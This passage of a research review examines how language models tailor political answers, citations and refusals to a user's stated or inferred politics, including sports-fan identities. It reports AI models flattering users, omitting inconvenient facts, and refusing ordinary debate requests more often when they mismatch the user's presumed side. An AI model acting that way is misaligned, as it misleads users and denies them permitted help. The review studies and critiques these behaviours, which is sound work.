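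Gemma 3 27B had one of the highest indexes, and Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest. In POLI-SHIFT, Gemma 3 27B was also near the top and Llama 3.1 8B was again at the bottom, with a gap of 0.47 points. The experiments used different languages, questions and cues, so their agreement suggests that some models consistently adapt to the user more than others. But a low index doesn't always show independence, because a model that agrees equally with both statements in a pair scores zero for every user. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with more than 90% of the Brazilian statements whoever the user was. The small differences on corruption, where nearly all the models agreed with most statements, may have a similar cause.

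In *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, an article about the Brazilian experiment for the research funder FAPESP, La Banca (2026) wrote that the models' responses omit facts and opinions that conflict with the user's view. The experiment can't support that claim, because the models could only choose one of five levels of agreement.

Before elections, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that compares users' opinions with answers supplied by the parties. For *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner and colleagues put 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements to six models and introduced the user as the leader of one of the groups in parliament. An answer scored 100 if it matched the party's, 0 if it was the opposite and 50 if only one of the two was neutral. The table shows how much ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with each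 leader's party.

| Leader's party | No identity given | "I am" the leader | "You are" the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| CDU/CSU (conservatives) | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |

When the leader was the user, agreement with the leader's party rose in all six cases, by between 4.7 points (SPD) and 11.3 points (AfD). In *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber*, Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots biographies of German voters as well as politicians. They also found that AfD supporters had a particularly strong influence, and feared that chatbots could amplify extremist views. In Batzner and colleagues' results, however, ChatGPT-3.5 agreed least with the AfD to begin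 with, so agreement with that party had the most room to rise.

Bleick and colleagues found no tendency for larger models to be more sycophantic. Soares and colleagues likewise found no significant relationship between a model's size and its chameleon index.

### Whether the models were playing a role

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that models probably treated the Republican introduction partly as an instruction to role-play. In that case, the models would be giving users what they appeared to ask for, which is less worrying than changing their own verdicts to suit them. The researchers give two reasons why role-play can't be the whole explanation, but neither is convincing.

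They point out that models predicted that even an unidentified requester would want the Democratic answer, although that prompt didn't tell them to take a side. This may show how models interpret an ordinary survey question, but it doesn't show how they interpret the Republican introduction. A model that treated the introduction as an instruction to sound conservative would also predict that the requester wanted a conservative answer.

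They also argue that a model with strong left-wing commitments should resist an instruction to write like a conservative, yet the models furthest to the left moved the most (a correlation of 0.80). But a model that obeys such an instruction should end up in about the same place wherever it started, so those that began further left would move further.

Other wordings provide better evidence. The Heritage Foundation researcher did not ask for a view "as" anyone, and the answers still moved to the right, though less than for the conservative Republican. The Brazilian prompt separates the user from the model even more clearly: "You are talking to a user who identifies with the left". This is hard to mistake for an instruction to be left-wing, yet all 21 models moved toward the user. The models may have interpreted the system prompt as a request to take the user's politics into account, but that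 would still be adapting to the user.

POLI-SHIFT is vulnerable to the role-play problem. Its biographies contain no instruction, but each is written in the first person and leads straight into a survey question, such as whether "you" favour military aid to Israel. A model could take the biography as a description of the respondent and answer as that person.

The two kinds of prompt in *GermanPartiesQA* allow a more direct comparison. For the leaders of the Greens and the Left, ChatGPT-3.5's answers moved about three to four points further with "I am" than with "You are". Repeated runs usually differed by only about one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. "You are" moved the answers at least as far as "I am" for the leaders of the CDU/CSU, the AfD and, by a small margin, the SPD. If "I am" worked only as a weak hint to play the role, this should have happened for every leader.

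In the version published in October 2025, Batzner and colleagues nevertheless attributed the shifts to "persona-based steerability" rather than sycophancy. That explanation fits an experiment with famous politicians, because a model can imitate their public statements without guessing what a supporter would like to hear. It fits the Brazilian experiment less well, because there the model was told only which side the user was on. Imitation probably accounts for part of the shift in several of these experiments, but nobody has measured how much.

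### What models assume about an unidentified requester

Törnberg and Schimmel also used their probe of what the requester "wants to hear" to question the models' baseline left lean. For each of the 30 most partisan panel questions, a model named the answer the requester wanted before giving its own. When the requester was unidentified, models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 60% to 93%, and the typical Republican answer only 11% of the time. Because the Democratic rate was not much higher for a declared progressive, the researchers concluded that models lean left partly because they imagine an academic is asking and adjust their answers to suit.

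The models' descriptions of this imagined person don't fit that account very well. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), they placed the unidentified requester at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle. A model may also name the Democratic answer as the one the requester wants because it treats that answer as correct and assumes the requester wants a correct answer. Since the models gave their own answer and the one they expected the requester to want in the same reply, the experiment can't show that the expectation caused the model's own choice.

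Changing the imagined requester is a better test. If models leaned left mainly to please an academic, their answers should move well to the right when the requester is a retiree or an ordinary American. On average, they barely moved in the comparison of neutral controls. GPT-5 was a partial exception. Its distance from the Democrats' answers rose from 0.17 to 0.32 for an ordinary American, more than a fifth of the way to the 0.82 it reached for a conservative Republican. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved slightly toward the Democrats. Trying to please an imagined academic may therefore explain some of GPT-5's lean, but it explains little of the lean all six models share.

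### Demographic traits and choice of words

POLI-SHIFT's biographies also show that models mostly do not infer a requester's politics from other facts about them. After setting aside the variation explained by other factors, political label accounted for 12% to 37% of what remained in the open-weight models' answers, while no other trait accounted for more than 2%. Changing the race, age or education of a White user in their 40s with a secondary education moved a model's average answer by at most 0.22 points, and usually by much less. Many of the race effects and some of the age effects were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the repeated use of the same questions and biographies.

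The main exception was a user who described themselves as non-binary. The open-weight models' answers to non-binary users were 0.16 to 0.28 points more liberal than their answers to men. For GPT-6 Luna, the shift was 0.17 points, the same size as the opposite shift for users who called themselves conservative. Models may treat "non-binary", unlike age or schooling, as a sign of liberal politics. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the shift was only 0.03 points.

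A requester's vocabulary can reveal their side as well. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found overall reversal rates for contested terms of 16.9% for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones, but these figures average two formats with quite different results. The rates were 24.0% and 7.3% in multiple-choice questions, and 9.8% and 1.2% in free text. Nearly all the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which had a rate of 20.9%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed below 1%. The free-text rate is uncertain because, for the open-weight models, it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which LLM judge scored the answers.

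The effect of contested terms varied by subject. They moved answers by an average of 1.10 points on Gaza and 1.01 on gun control. Wording mattered least on immigration, where terms such as "undocumented" and "illegal" moved answers by an average of only 0.28 points.

It is less clear that these shifts are a response to the requester. One version of a question about British military aid referred to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other to "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation". The word "unprovoked" is a claim about the war, and a model that accepts it has a reason to support military aid regardless of who is asking.

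The rankings of the models also suggest that loaded words do more than reveal the requester's politics. If that were their only effect, the models that responded most to a stated political label should also have responded most to wording. But Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest gap between liberal and conservative users and the smallest wording effect of any open-weight model. Command A had the smallest gap between users, yet its multiple-choice answers moved by 1.19 points when the wording changed. The wording results are therefore good evidence that partisans who phrase questions differently will get different answers, but weaker evidence that the model is taking their side.

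### Uneven refusals

Some models refused to answer conservatives more often than liberals. On the first attempt, Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of POLI-SHIFT's questions from conservatives and 3.1% of those from liberals. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% from conservatives, 16.2% from liberals and 11.9% from ideologically neutral users. Haiku's refusal rate varied more by subject than by the user's ideology. It refused 72% of questions on abortion but only 4.5% of those on Gaza.

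The researchers resubmitted unanswered questions up to five times and left out those that still had no usable answer. Leaving them out could distort the gap if, for example, a model refused conservatives on the questions where its answers would have differed most. To check for this, they compared only questions that a model had answered for both a liberal and a conservative with otherwise identical biographies. Haiku's gap fell from 0.61 to 0.58 points.

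They also calculated the smallest and largest possible gaps if every missing answer had taken the most extreme value. Llama 4 Scout's gap would still be at least 0.77 points. Haiku's could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15, so its answers alone can't rule out that it takes no side, though that would require a very unlikely pattern of missing answers. Counting each missing answer as neutral gives Haiku a gap of 0.55.

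Even after the retries, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the questions with biographies, and it failed more often for conservatives (47%) than for liberals (37%). Most of the unusable replies gave an overview of the issue without choosing a rating. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reasonably excluded the model because they could not calculate a reliable gap for it. But an overview may be the fairest reply to a contested question, so the published gaps, which cover only models that readily picked a number, may overstate what users would encounter in conversation.

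### Agreement on size and disagreement on symmetry

The experiments use different scales, so the sizes of their effects can only be compared roughly. In POLI-SHIFT, the gap between liberal and conservative users was 15% to 37% of the scale. On the Political Compass Test, the Republican introduction alone moved GPT-4o by 15% of the scale and DeepSeek-R1 by 50%. In *GermanPartiesQA*, ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with the CDU/CSU was 63.4 out of 100 when that party's leader was asking and 45.4 when the leader of the Greens was, a difference of 18 points. The largest shifts came from the test that named both a party and an ideology and asked for "your view" on that basis. Even the smaller shifts are large enough to change whether a model appears to support or oppose some policies.

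The experiments do not agree on which requesters cause the larger shift.

| Experiment | Compared with | Larger shift toward |
|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel | No introduction | Conservatives, in all 6 models |
| Soares and colleagues | Empty system prompt | Right-wing users, in most of 21 models |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues | An ideologically neutral user | Liberals, in 6 of 8 models |
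| Batzner and colleagues | No introduction | Neither side consistently (ChatGPT-3.5) |

A ceiling effect explains much of Törnberg and Schimmel's 8-to-1 ratio. The models' answers were already closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of questions, so a progressive requester could raise that share by only 23 to 30 points. The progressive introduction raised it by 10 to 17 points, while the conservative introduction lowered it by 28 to 62 points out of a possible 70 to 77. As fractions of the maximum possible shift, the two changes are much more alike. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling would produce this pattern. They argue mainly against the idea that training has made models resist conservative requesters, and their results count against it.

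The distance measure exaggerates the difference further. If most Democrats choose B and a model moves from B to A, its answer moves left but away from the Democrats, so the measure counts this as the opposite of accommodation. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four answers per question, the progressive introduction's average effect on the distance from Democrats was zero. Dividing by a number so close to zero can make a ratio almost arbitrarily large, so "8 to 1" is not a reliable measure of how much more models accommodate conservatives.

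The Brazilian results partly support the ceiling explanation. Grok 4.1 was the only model that leaned right before it was given any information about the user, and it was one of the few that moved further for left-wing users than for right-wing ones. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did too, although it started on the left. Another possible cause, according to Soares and colleagues, is that their right-wing statements were harder to agree with than their left-wing ones. Models would then have rejected them at first and had further to move for right-wing users.

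POLI-SHIFT suggests the opposite, but it measures shifts from a different starting point, the model's answers to an ideologically neutral user. Gemma 3 27B moved 0.90 points for liberals and 0.57 for conservatives. A neutral user may draw a left-leaning model toward the centre, which would leave it more room to move left and less to move right. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Scout still moved slightly further for conservatives. The choice of starting point doesn't affect the gap between a model's answers to liberals and its answers to conservatives.

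A larger shift does not mean more agreeable answers, either. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, progressive Democrats received answers closer to their own party's on 85% to 93% of questions. The models moved much further for conservative Republicans, but gave them answers closer to their party's on roughly 57% to 86%. In *GermanPartiesQA*, the AfD's leader produced the largest rise in agreement with a user's own party, but ChatGPT-3.5's answers to her still matched the positions of the CDU/CSU and the FDP better than those of the AfD.

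## Free-text experiments with partisan requesters

Most people who ask an assistant about politics get a few paragraphs of prose rather than a rating from 1 to 5. Free-text experiments score that prose, so they can also show which facts an answer leaves out. In these experiments, too, assistants' answers shift toward the requester's side, but the size of the shift depends heavily on the model and on how the requester's affiliation is disclosed.

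An early free-text experiment measured only how often chatbots agreed with the user. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, rewrote 333 opinionated tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism as messages to five chatbots, including ChatGPT-3.5. The replies agreed with the user about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.63 to 6.22 across chatbots. The tweets were not paired with matching tweets that took the opposite view, so a chatbot that agreed that climate change is a grave threat might have told a climate sceptic the same thing. The messages also gave no information about the user's group beyond what the opinion implied.

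### Separating what users say from who they are

Fu and colleagues varied the user's opinion and the user's group independently. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 policy dilemmas, 90 each on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each dilemma, it also wrote a short news event containing facts that support both sides. In one event, the breakup of a large technology company raises the number of new startups by 40% but makes cloud services 18% more expensive. Two annotators checked 30 of the events and judged 95% of them balanced.

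Each model commented on every event in four conditions:

| | No stated opinion | Stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| **No profile** | Event only (baseline) | Event and opinion |
| **Profile** | Event and profile | Event, profile and opinion |

The profiles described nine groups of voters from the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology. Four groups lean left, four lean right, and the "Stressed Sideliners" are in the centre. The opinions were first-person arguments for one side, based on the facts in the event. Three judge models scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The researchers averaged the three scores and subtracted the baseline score to get the shift. For example, if a model's answer scored −1 with the event alone and +5 with a conservative profile added, the shift would be +6.

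All 13 models shifted toward the user's presumed side when they had only a profile, but those that responded most to profiles tended to respond least to opinions. Kimi K2.5 followed profiles and moved against opinions. GLM-4.7 also followed profiles, with a gap of 14.4 points between right-leaning and left-leaning ones, but responded little to opinions. Llama-3.3-70B mainly followed opinions, and Mistral Small 3.2 also responded more to opinions (a gap of 8.3 points) than to profiles (4.0). Qwen3-32B barely responded to opinions (1.1).

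Fu and colleagues do not explain why Kimi K2.5 moved against users' opinions. A one-sided argument may have prompted it to present the other side, which many users would find useful. If so, it was balancing the opinions users expressed while still writing for their stated group.

A more partisan profile did not always produce a more partisan answer. Six models moved 1.2 to 4.0 points less to the right for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", the most right-wing group, than for the more moderate "Committed Conservatives". These models tended to write about Faith and Flag Conservatives as outside analysts rather than adopt the group's point of view.

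### What the profiles told the models

The profiles described the groups' views as well as naming the groups. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives described them as economically conservative and strongly supportive of Donald Trump, and reported that 75% of them favour military strength over diplomacy. This gave the model direct information about two of the five policy areas, so it did not need to guess the group's views on those areas from its party or religion. This may be one reason the effects were so large.

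The system prompt also told the model that it was writing for a user with this background, which strongly hinted that the profile should shape the answer. Fu and colleagues tested whether placement mattered by moving the profile into the user's message for Qwen3-32B and the opinion into the system prompt for Llama-3.3-70B. Both effects remained statistically significant across 30 events. The test covered only two models and did not show what happens without that hint.

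### Users who reveal both their group and their opinion

When users supplied both a profile and an opinion, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Ignoring direction, the average shifts from each signal alone added up to between 6.6 and 10.5 points, depending on the model. The average shift from both together was 3.8 to 7.1 points, close to the larger of the two separate shifts.

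Opposing signals should partly cancel, but the combined shift also fell short when the opinion matched the profile. The most likely reason is that the signals overlap. A conservative profile already indicates which side to favour, so a conservative opinion on the same subject adds little information. A 200-word answer that already makes the conservative argument also has limited room to become more conservative.

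The calculation probably exaggerates the shortfall. Suppose neither signal has any effect, but answers vary randomly by 2 points in either direction. Each signal alone would appear to cause an average shift of 2 points, for a total of 4, while the two together would still show a shift of 2. Some of the shortfall may also come from differences in the text of the opinions, which GPT-4.1 wrote in the group's voice when there was a profile but which did not reveal the writer's identity when there was none.

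The requester's profile and opinion conflicted most visibly when a Committed Conservative voiced a left-leaning opinion. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved about seven points to the right. But Kimi K2.5 also moved right in response to left-leaning opinions when it was given no profile, so part of its shift may come from its tendency to contradict the requester.

GPT-4.1 also struggled to write opinions that contradicted a group's usual politics. Its supposedly right-leaning text on parental leave for the "Outsider Left" ends by calling for paid leave to be "a right, not a favor". If some of the left-leaning texts for conservatives failed the same way, a model that moved right could have been agreeing with what the user actually wrote. Human annotators found that only 78% of a sample of these texts clearly reflected the assigned group, but did not report a similar problem with the texts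 written without a group.

### One-sided answers and missing facts

The judges also looked for signs of bias in the text. They flagged one-sided structure when an answer treated one position as the only defensible one, and selective evidence when it left out one side's facts. In one example of selective evidence, a Faith and Flag Conservative user complained to Llama-3.3-70B about the cost of new air quality rules. The model's answer discussed the burden on small businesses and families but didn't mention a 22% rise in renewable energy investment reported in the same news item.

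On average, the judges flagged selective evidence in 9% of baseline answers, 20% when the prompt included a user profile, 28% when it included an opinion and 39% when it included both. Fu and colleagues argue that a shift caused by the user's identity is harder to notice because the answer appears more balanced and the user has not stated a view for it to echo.

The results for individual models complicate the first part of that argument. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judges flagged for one-sided structure.

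| Model | Baseline | Profile | Opinion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 | 18 | 30 | 38 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44 | 59 | 37 | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20 | 17 | 63 | 45 |

Kimi K2.5's answers were more openly one-sided when it was given the user's profile than when it was given the user's opinion. Llama-3.3-70B did the reverse, and its answers with a profile were slightly less one-sided than at baseline. How obvious the bias is therefore seems to depend largely on which signal a model responds to. The second part of the argument is stronger, because a user who complains about regulation can recognise the complaint in the reply, but a user whose profile was stored months ago may not realise that it affected the answer.

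### Whether the model's own persona protects against side-taking

A developer might try to reduce side-taking by giving the assistant a fixed political persona. Fu and colleagues tested this by assigning five models the persona of an Outsider Left voter, a Stressed Sideliner or a Faith and Flag Conservative, then repeating all four conditions.

The model's persona affected its initial answers, explaining between 11% and 25% of the variation in their scores. It was the strongest influence on DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, but for o4-mini the user's profile mattered more. In all five models, the persona explained almost none of the variation in how far users then moved the answers.

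In an invented example, a model with a conservative persona starts at +4 and one with a centrist persona starts at 0. A left-wing user moves both three points to the left, to +1 and −3. The centrist persona changes the model's baseline lean but does not make it less responsive to the user. The experiment did not test whether telling the model to resist users' politics would work.

### How reliable the scores are

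The three judges ranked the baseline answers very similarly, with correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less about how far answers had shifted, with correlations of at least 0.62 when users supplied only a profile and between 0.38 and 0.76 when they supplied both a profile and an opinion.

Human ratings of 100 answers had a correlation of 0.63 with the judges' scores, but all the answers came from the combined condition. Fu and colleagues chose this condition because the judges agreed least about it, so the correlation may be higher in other conditions. They did not compare human ratings with the judges' scores for answers based only on a profile, which provide the evidence for their main finding.

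The scale may also make answers seem more extreme than they are. The judges gave the Llama answer about air quality a score of +8.5, in the range for answers that explicitly prioritize right-leaning values. Yet the answer called the regulations well-intentioned and suggested balancing environmental and economic needs. Many readers would probably consider it only moderately conservative.

### A party label in the assistant's memory

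In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested a shorter cue with no instructions. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some with the stored memory "The user identifies as a Republican", answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, all of them received the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that contained a false claim or conspiracy theory.

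Hagar measured the balance of the first three sources in each answer, from −1 if all of them leaned left to +1 if all leaned right. Without a memory, every model's sources leaned left on average, with balances between −0.10 and −0.36. The Republican memory moved the balance 0.125 to the right, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. The Democratic memory moved it only 0.035 to the left, too little to distinguish from no change. As in some questionnaire experiments, there may have been less room for a shift to the left because the answers already leaned that way.

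When Hagar examined the six models separately, the Republican memory had a clear effect in only two. GPT-6.1 Sol shifted more than the other, by 0.24, but its citations still leaned slightly left. This change is much smaller than those Fu and colleagues found, but the outcomes are not directly comparable, because an assistant can cite the same sources and draw a different conclusion from them. Memories that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker had no clear effect, although these jobs are associated with opposite parties in the United States.

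A stored memory that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about election integrity moved citations to the right about as much as the Republican label did. With that memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The OpenAI models never cited that article.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), a user who said "I am a Republican" before asking about healthcare got an answer that moved quickly to Republican priorities, such as reducing government involvement. Without that statement, the answer began with high costs and uneven access. The two answers covered similar material, but in a different order and with different emphasis.

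### Political conversations with deployed assistants

Fu and colleagues tested single replies but suggest that models might accommodate users more over a longer exchange. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) supports this for stated opinions. Llama 4 Maverick took the user's side on 34% of 38 topics when users asked direct questions, and on 95% when they argued their case over a conversation.

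*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of 7,500 conversations with six systems. In the conversations about abortion, a scripted user revealed a liberal, conservative or undecided view over several messages, asked whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The judges counted an overview that took no position as a refusal.

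GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. They averaged 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing, 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative users. The assistant moved toward both partisan groups by similar amounts, but strong liberals received an answer close to their own position, while strong conservatives received a compromise.

The other five systems refused at least three quarters of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but in no more than 5% of its answers to any other group. Those positions were moderate on average, so its treatment of the groups differed mainly in how often it took one. When DeepSeek V4 Flash answered, it averaged 0.09 for strong conservatives and as high as 8.21 for other groups, but these averages are based on fewer than a quarter of its replies. When Timoneda assumed that the missing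 answers would have contradicted the pattern as strongly as possible, only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion remained.

DeepSeek and Mistral replied sympathetically to users on both sides before refusing to answer the question, so a test that scored only the final answer would not have captured this sympathy. DeepSeek's replies to the user's last opening statement averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals.

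How much the systems accommodated users depended as much on the subject as on the system. All six accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, Timoneda's harmless comparison, but all condemned Nazism even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four systems gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost the same answer. On a scale where 10 represents the scientific consensus, Grok 4.3's answers fell from 9.64 for an unidentified user to 6.78 for a strong sceptic.

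These users stated opinions without naming a party, but the systems could still infer their general politics. To see whether this affected answers on other subjects, Timoneda had the users in the abortion conversations ask about gun control. Only Grok's answers on gun control varied with the user's views on abortion. The other systems could place the user on a political scale but did not tailor their answers accordingly. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, an older and much smaller study, found more carry-over in ChatGPT, whose answers to eight questions varied with political views that users had stated on unrelated subjects.

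A system's treatment of partisans can also change within months. In February 2026, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, although it rarely took a position. By July, Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. If every refusal is scored as neutral, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, which hides most of the difference.

### Debates in which one side has an advantage

Accommodation can also be much stronger for one side. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), a model moved toward the views of users who favoured more immigration but stayed close to neutral with users who wanted to restrict it. On AI adoption, it moved toward the views of both supporters and sceptics.

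*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance when users tried to persuade four Qwen and Llama models. In 5,376 debates reconstructed from the website Debate.org, the models' final replies endorsed left-wing users' arguments 39% of the time and right-wing users' arguments 15.5% of the time.

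To test whether models were only agreeing with the positions that left-wing users defended, Elbouanani and colleagues made simulated left-wing and right-wing users argue for the same position. For instance, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user opposes it as government overreach. After adjustment for other differences, the models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to endorse the left-wing user's argument. Because the users' arguments differed along with their politics, the models may have preferred left-wing reasoning more than left-wing people.

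The models became more accommodating as the debates went on. When simulated users could choose which position to defend, the models' endorsement of left-wing users' arguments rose from 48% to 82% over five turns. Their endorsement of radical-right users' arguments rose from 9% to 19%, still far below the left-wing rate after one turn.

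## Experiments with sports fans and religious believers

No published experiment appears to have asked an assistant to judge a dispute between two clubs, or two religious communities, for a member of each side. The closest evidence comes from two experiments. One tested refusals and included fans of every team in American football's National Football League (NFL), and the other looked at people who ask whether they should change religion.

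### Refusals that depend on who is asking

An assistant can favour the requester's side by refusing to argue for the other side. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra tested this in June 2024 with more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. The model is long out of date, but nobody appears to have repeated the sports-fan experiments with a newer one.

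Each conversation opened with a five-sentence biography of the user. GPT-3.5 itself wrote these biographies, five for each kind of user. For the requests that followed, GPT-4o wrote 30 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning ones on issues that divide Americans, and 45 for information that OpenAI's rules restricted, such as how to make a fake online account look legitimate. The researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some but not all of 22 trial users. GPT-4o then classified each reply as an answer or a refusal, counting a polite change of subject as a refusal.

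GPT-3.5 was much more willing to argue for the side the user already supported. The table shows how often it refused.

| Request | Conservative users | Liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% |

Some individual requests produced larger gaps. GPT-3.5 refused to write a policy for arming all teachers and school staff in 37 of 50 attempts by liberals and in none of 50 by conservatives. It refused to propose eliminating the Second Amendment, which protects gun ownership, in 39 of 50 attempts by conservatives and 8 of 50 by liberals. The user's politics made no significant difference to how often it refused requests for restricted information, so it was not simply more likely to refuse one group.

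The side-taking formula also works for refusals if the score is the share of right-leaning requests answered minus the share of left-leaning requests answered. Conservatives score 56 − 32 = 24 and liberals score 24 − 60 = −36, so side-taking is (24 + 36) / 2 = 30 percentage points. The midpoint between the two groups is only −6, so GPT-3.5 answered left-leaning and right-leaning requests at almost the same rate overall, and its refusals depended mainly on whether the request matched the user's politics. In POLI-SHIFT, by contrast, some models refused conservatives more often than liberals on the same survey questions.

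Li, Chen and Saphra call this pattern sycophancy, because the model withheld positions that the user would probably dislike. But a refusal may not please the user, since a conservative who asks for a gun-control proposal may need it to prepare for a debate. GPT-3.5 may also have refused because the request did not match the user's biography. A biography that praises small government, followed by a demand to nationalise all health care, could look like an attempt to trick the model. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but under either one, conservatives find it harder than liberals to get arguments for liberal positions.

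The percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary users met such refusals. The researchers had GPT-4o write requests for radical policies, then discarded those that GPT-3.5 always answered or always refused. This made differences between users easier to detect.

### What a favourite team tells the model

Among the NFL fans, GPT-3.5 refused supporters of the Los Angeles Chargers most often for all three kinds of request. Compared with Philadelphia Eagles fans, it refused them 5% more on restricted information, 7% more on right-leaning requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones. A guess about the fans' politics can't explain why it refused both kinds of political request more often. Li, Chen and Saphra suggest that the team's name, home city or fan base may have unwelcome associations.

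The wording of the biographies could also explain the refusal rates for Chargers fans. The same five biographies introduced these fans every time, so an unusual phrase in one or two of them could have raised all three rates. The researchers checked for this problem by writing second sets of biographies for Black and White users. The new sets changed how often GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information, but not how often it refused political requests. This gives some reassurance about the political results, but the check did not cover football teams.

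The more interesting result concerns the politics of each team's fans. To measure it, the researchers defined "guardrail conservatism", where guardrails are the restrictions that lead a model to refuse. They first listed how often GPT-3.5 refused each request from a given user. They then correlated that list with the average list for conservatives and with the average list for liberals, and subtracted the second correlation from the first:

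guardrail conservatism = correlation with conservatives − correlation with liberals

A group's score is the average over its five biographies. If, hypothetically, the model's refusals for a fan had a correlation of 0.70 with its refusals for conservatives and 0.55 with its refusals for liberals, the fan would score the difference, 0.15. A positive score means that the model's pattern of refusals for the fan was closer to its pattern for conservatives than for liberals.

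The scores followed real voting patterns quite closely. Older users scored as more conservative than younger ones, men as more conservative than women, and White users as more conservative than Black users. The one Cuban-American biography scored −0.05, compared with −0.23 and −0.28 for the two Mexican-American ones, and Cuban Americans are more Republican than other Hispanic Americans. These results can be reconciled with POLI-SHIFT, in which race and age barely changed models' answers, because a correlation compares the pattern of refusals and not their number. A user can therefore resemble a conservative on this measure and still receive nearly the same treatment as everyone else.

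Across the NFL's 32 teams, guardrail conservatism had a correlation of 0.42 with the share of Republicans among a team's fans, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between teams. Dallas Cowboys fans, whom GPT-3.5 treated like conservatives, fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 may have relied on more than a team's location, because in two pairs of teams that share a city, guardrail conservatism was higher for the team with more Republican fans. Rams fans are more Republican than Chargers fans (47% against 41%), and Jets fans slightly more than Giants fans (40% against 38%). Two pairs are weak evidence, however, since guessing would rank both correctly a quarter of the time.

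GPT-3.5 treated the user's team as a clue to their politics and accommodated those presumed politics, rather than supporting the team itself. The requests concerned border walls, abortion and fake accounts, and none asked the model to compare the Cowboys with the Eagles. A liberal who supports the Cowboys could therefore be treated like a conservative.

Models do not always connect teams with politics in this way. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) tested the effect of the model's own favourite team, not the user's. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 short exchanges in which it named a team from the American South as its favourite, and another on 98 exchanges with teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Both copies answered nine political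 questions differently from the original model, but their answers were mostly similar to each other. For example, both became more favourable to gun rights and also supported abortion.

Terry suggests that the training may only have taught the model to voice opinions, since the original usually denied having any. The retrained copies also contradicted themselves more often, so part of the change may be noise. The experiment is a reason not to assume that other models share the pattern in GPT-3.5's refusals, although a model having a favourite team differs from a model answering a fan.

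### Disputes between rival fans

The obvious test for sport would be to ask an assistant, once as a fan of each side, whether a referee's decision was right or which of two players is better. Nobody appears to have published such a test. *Ronaldo's a poser!* (2025) comes closest in subject. It studies how the use of generative AI shapes a forum debate about the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo, but it examines the arguments people post, not whether an assistant's verdict changes with the asker's favourite player.

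*Do they mean 'us'?* (Govindarajan, Zang and colleagues, 2024) provides suitable material for such a test in its collection of more than 6 million comments that NFL fans wrote during games. Each team has its own forum on Reddit, so the collection contains both sides' reactions to the same events. It also includes each team's estimated chance of winning at the time of each comment. To study how fans refer to their own team and its opponent, the researchers used language models to label a large sample of the comments.

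Real fans reveal their allegiance less formally than the biographies in the GPT-3.5 experiment did. They write "we" and "us", or name nobody. One fan wrote "What a conservative play call", and readers need to know which forum the comment came from and who was losing to see that the fan is complaining about their own team. In a sample of 1,499 comments, 76% of references were to the fan's own team and 15% were to the opponent. Govindarajan and colleagues also found that fans mentioned their own team less often as its chances improved.

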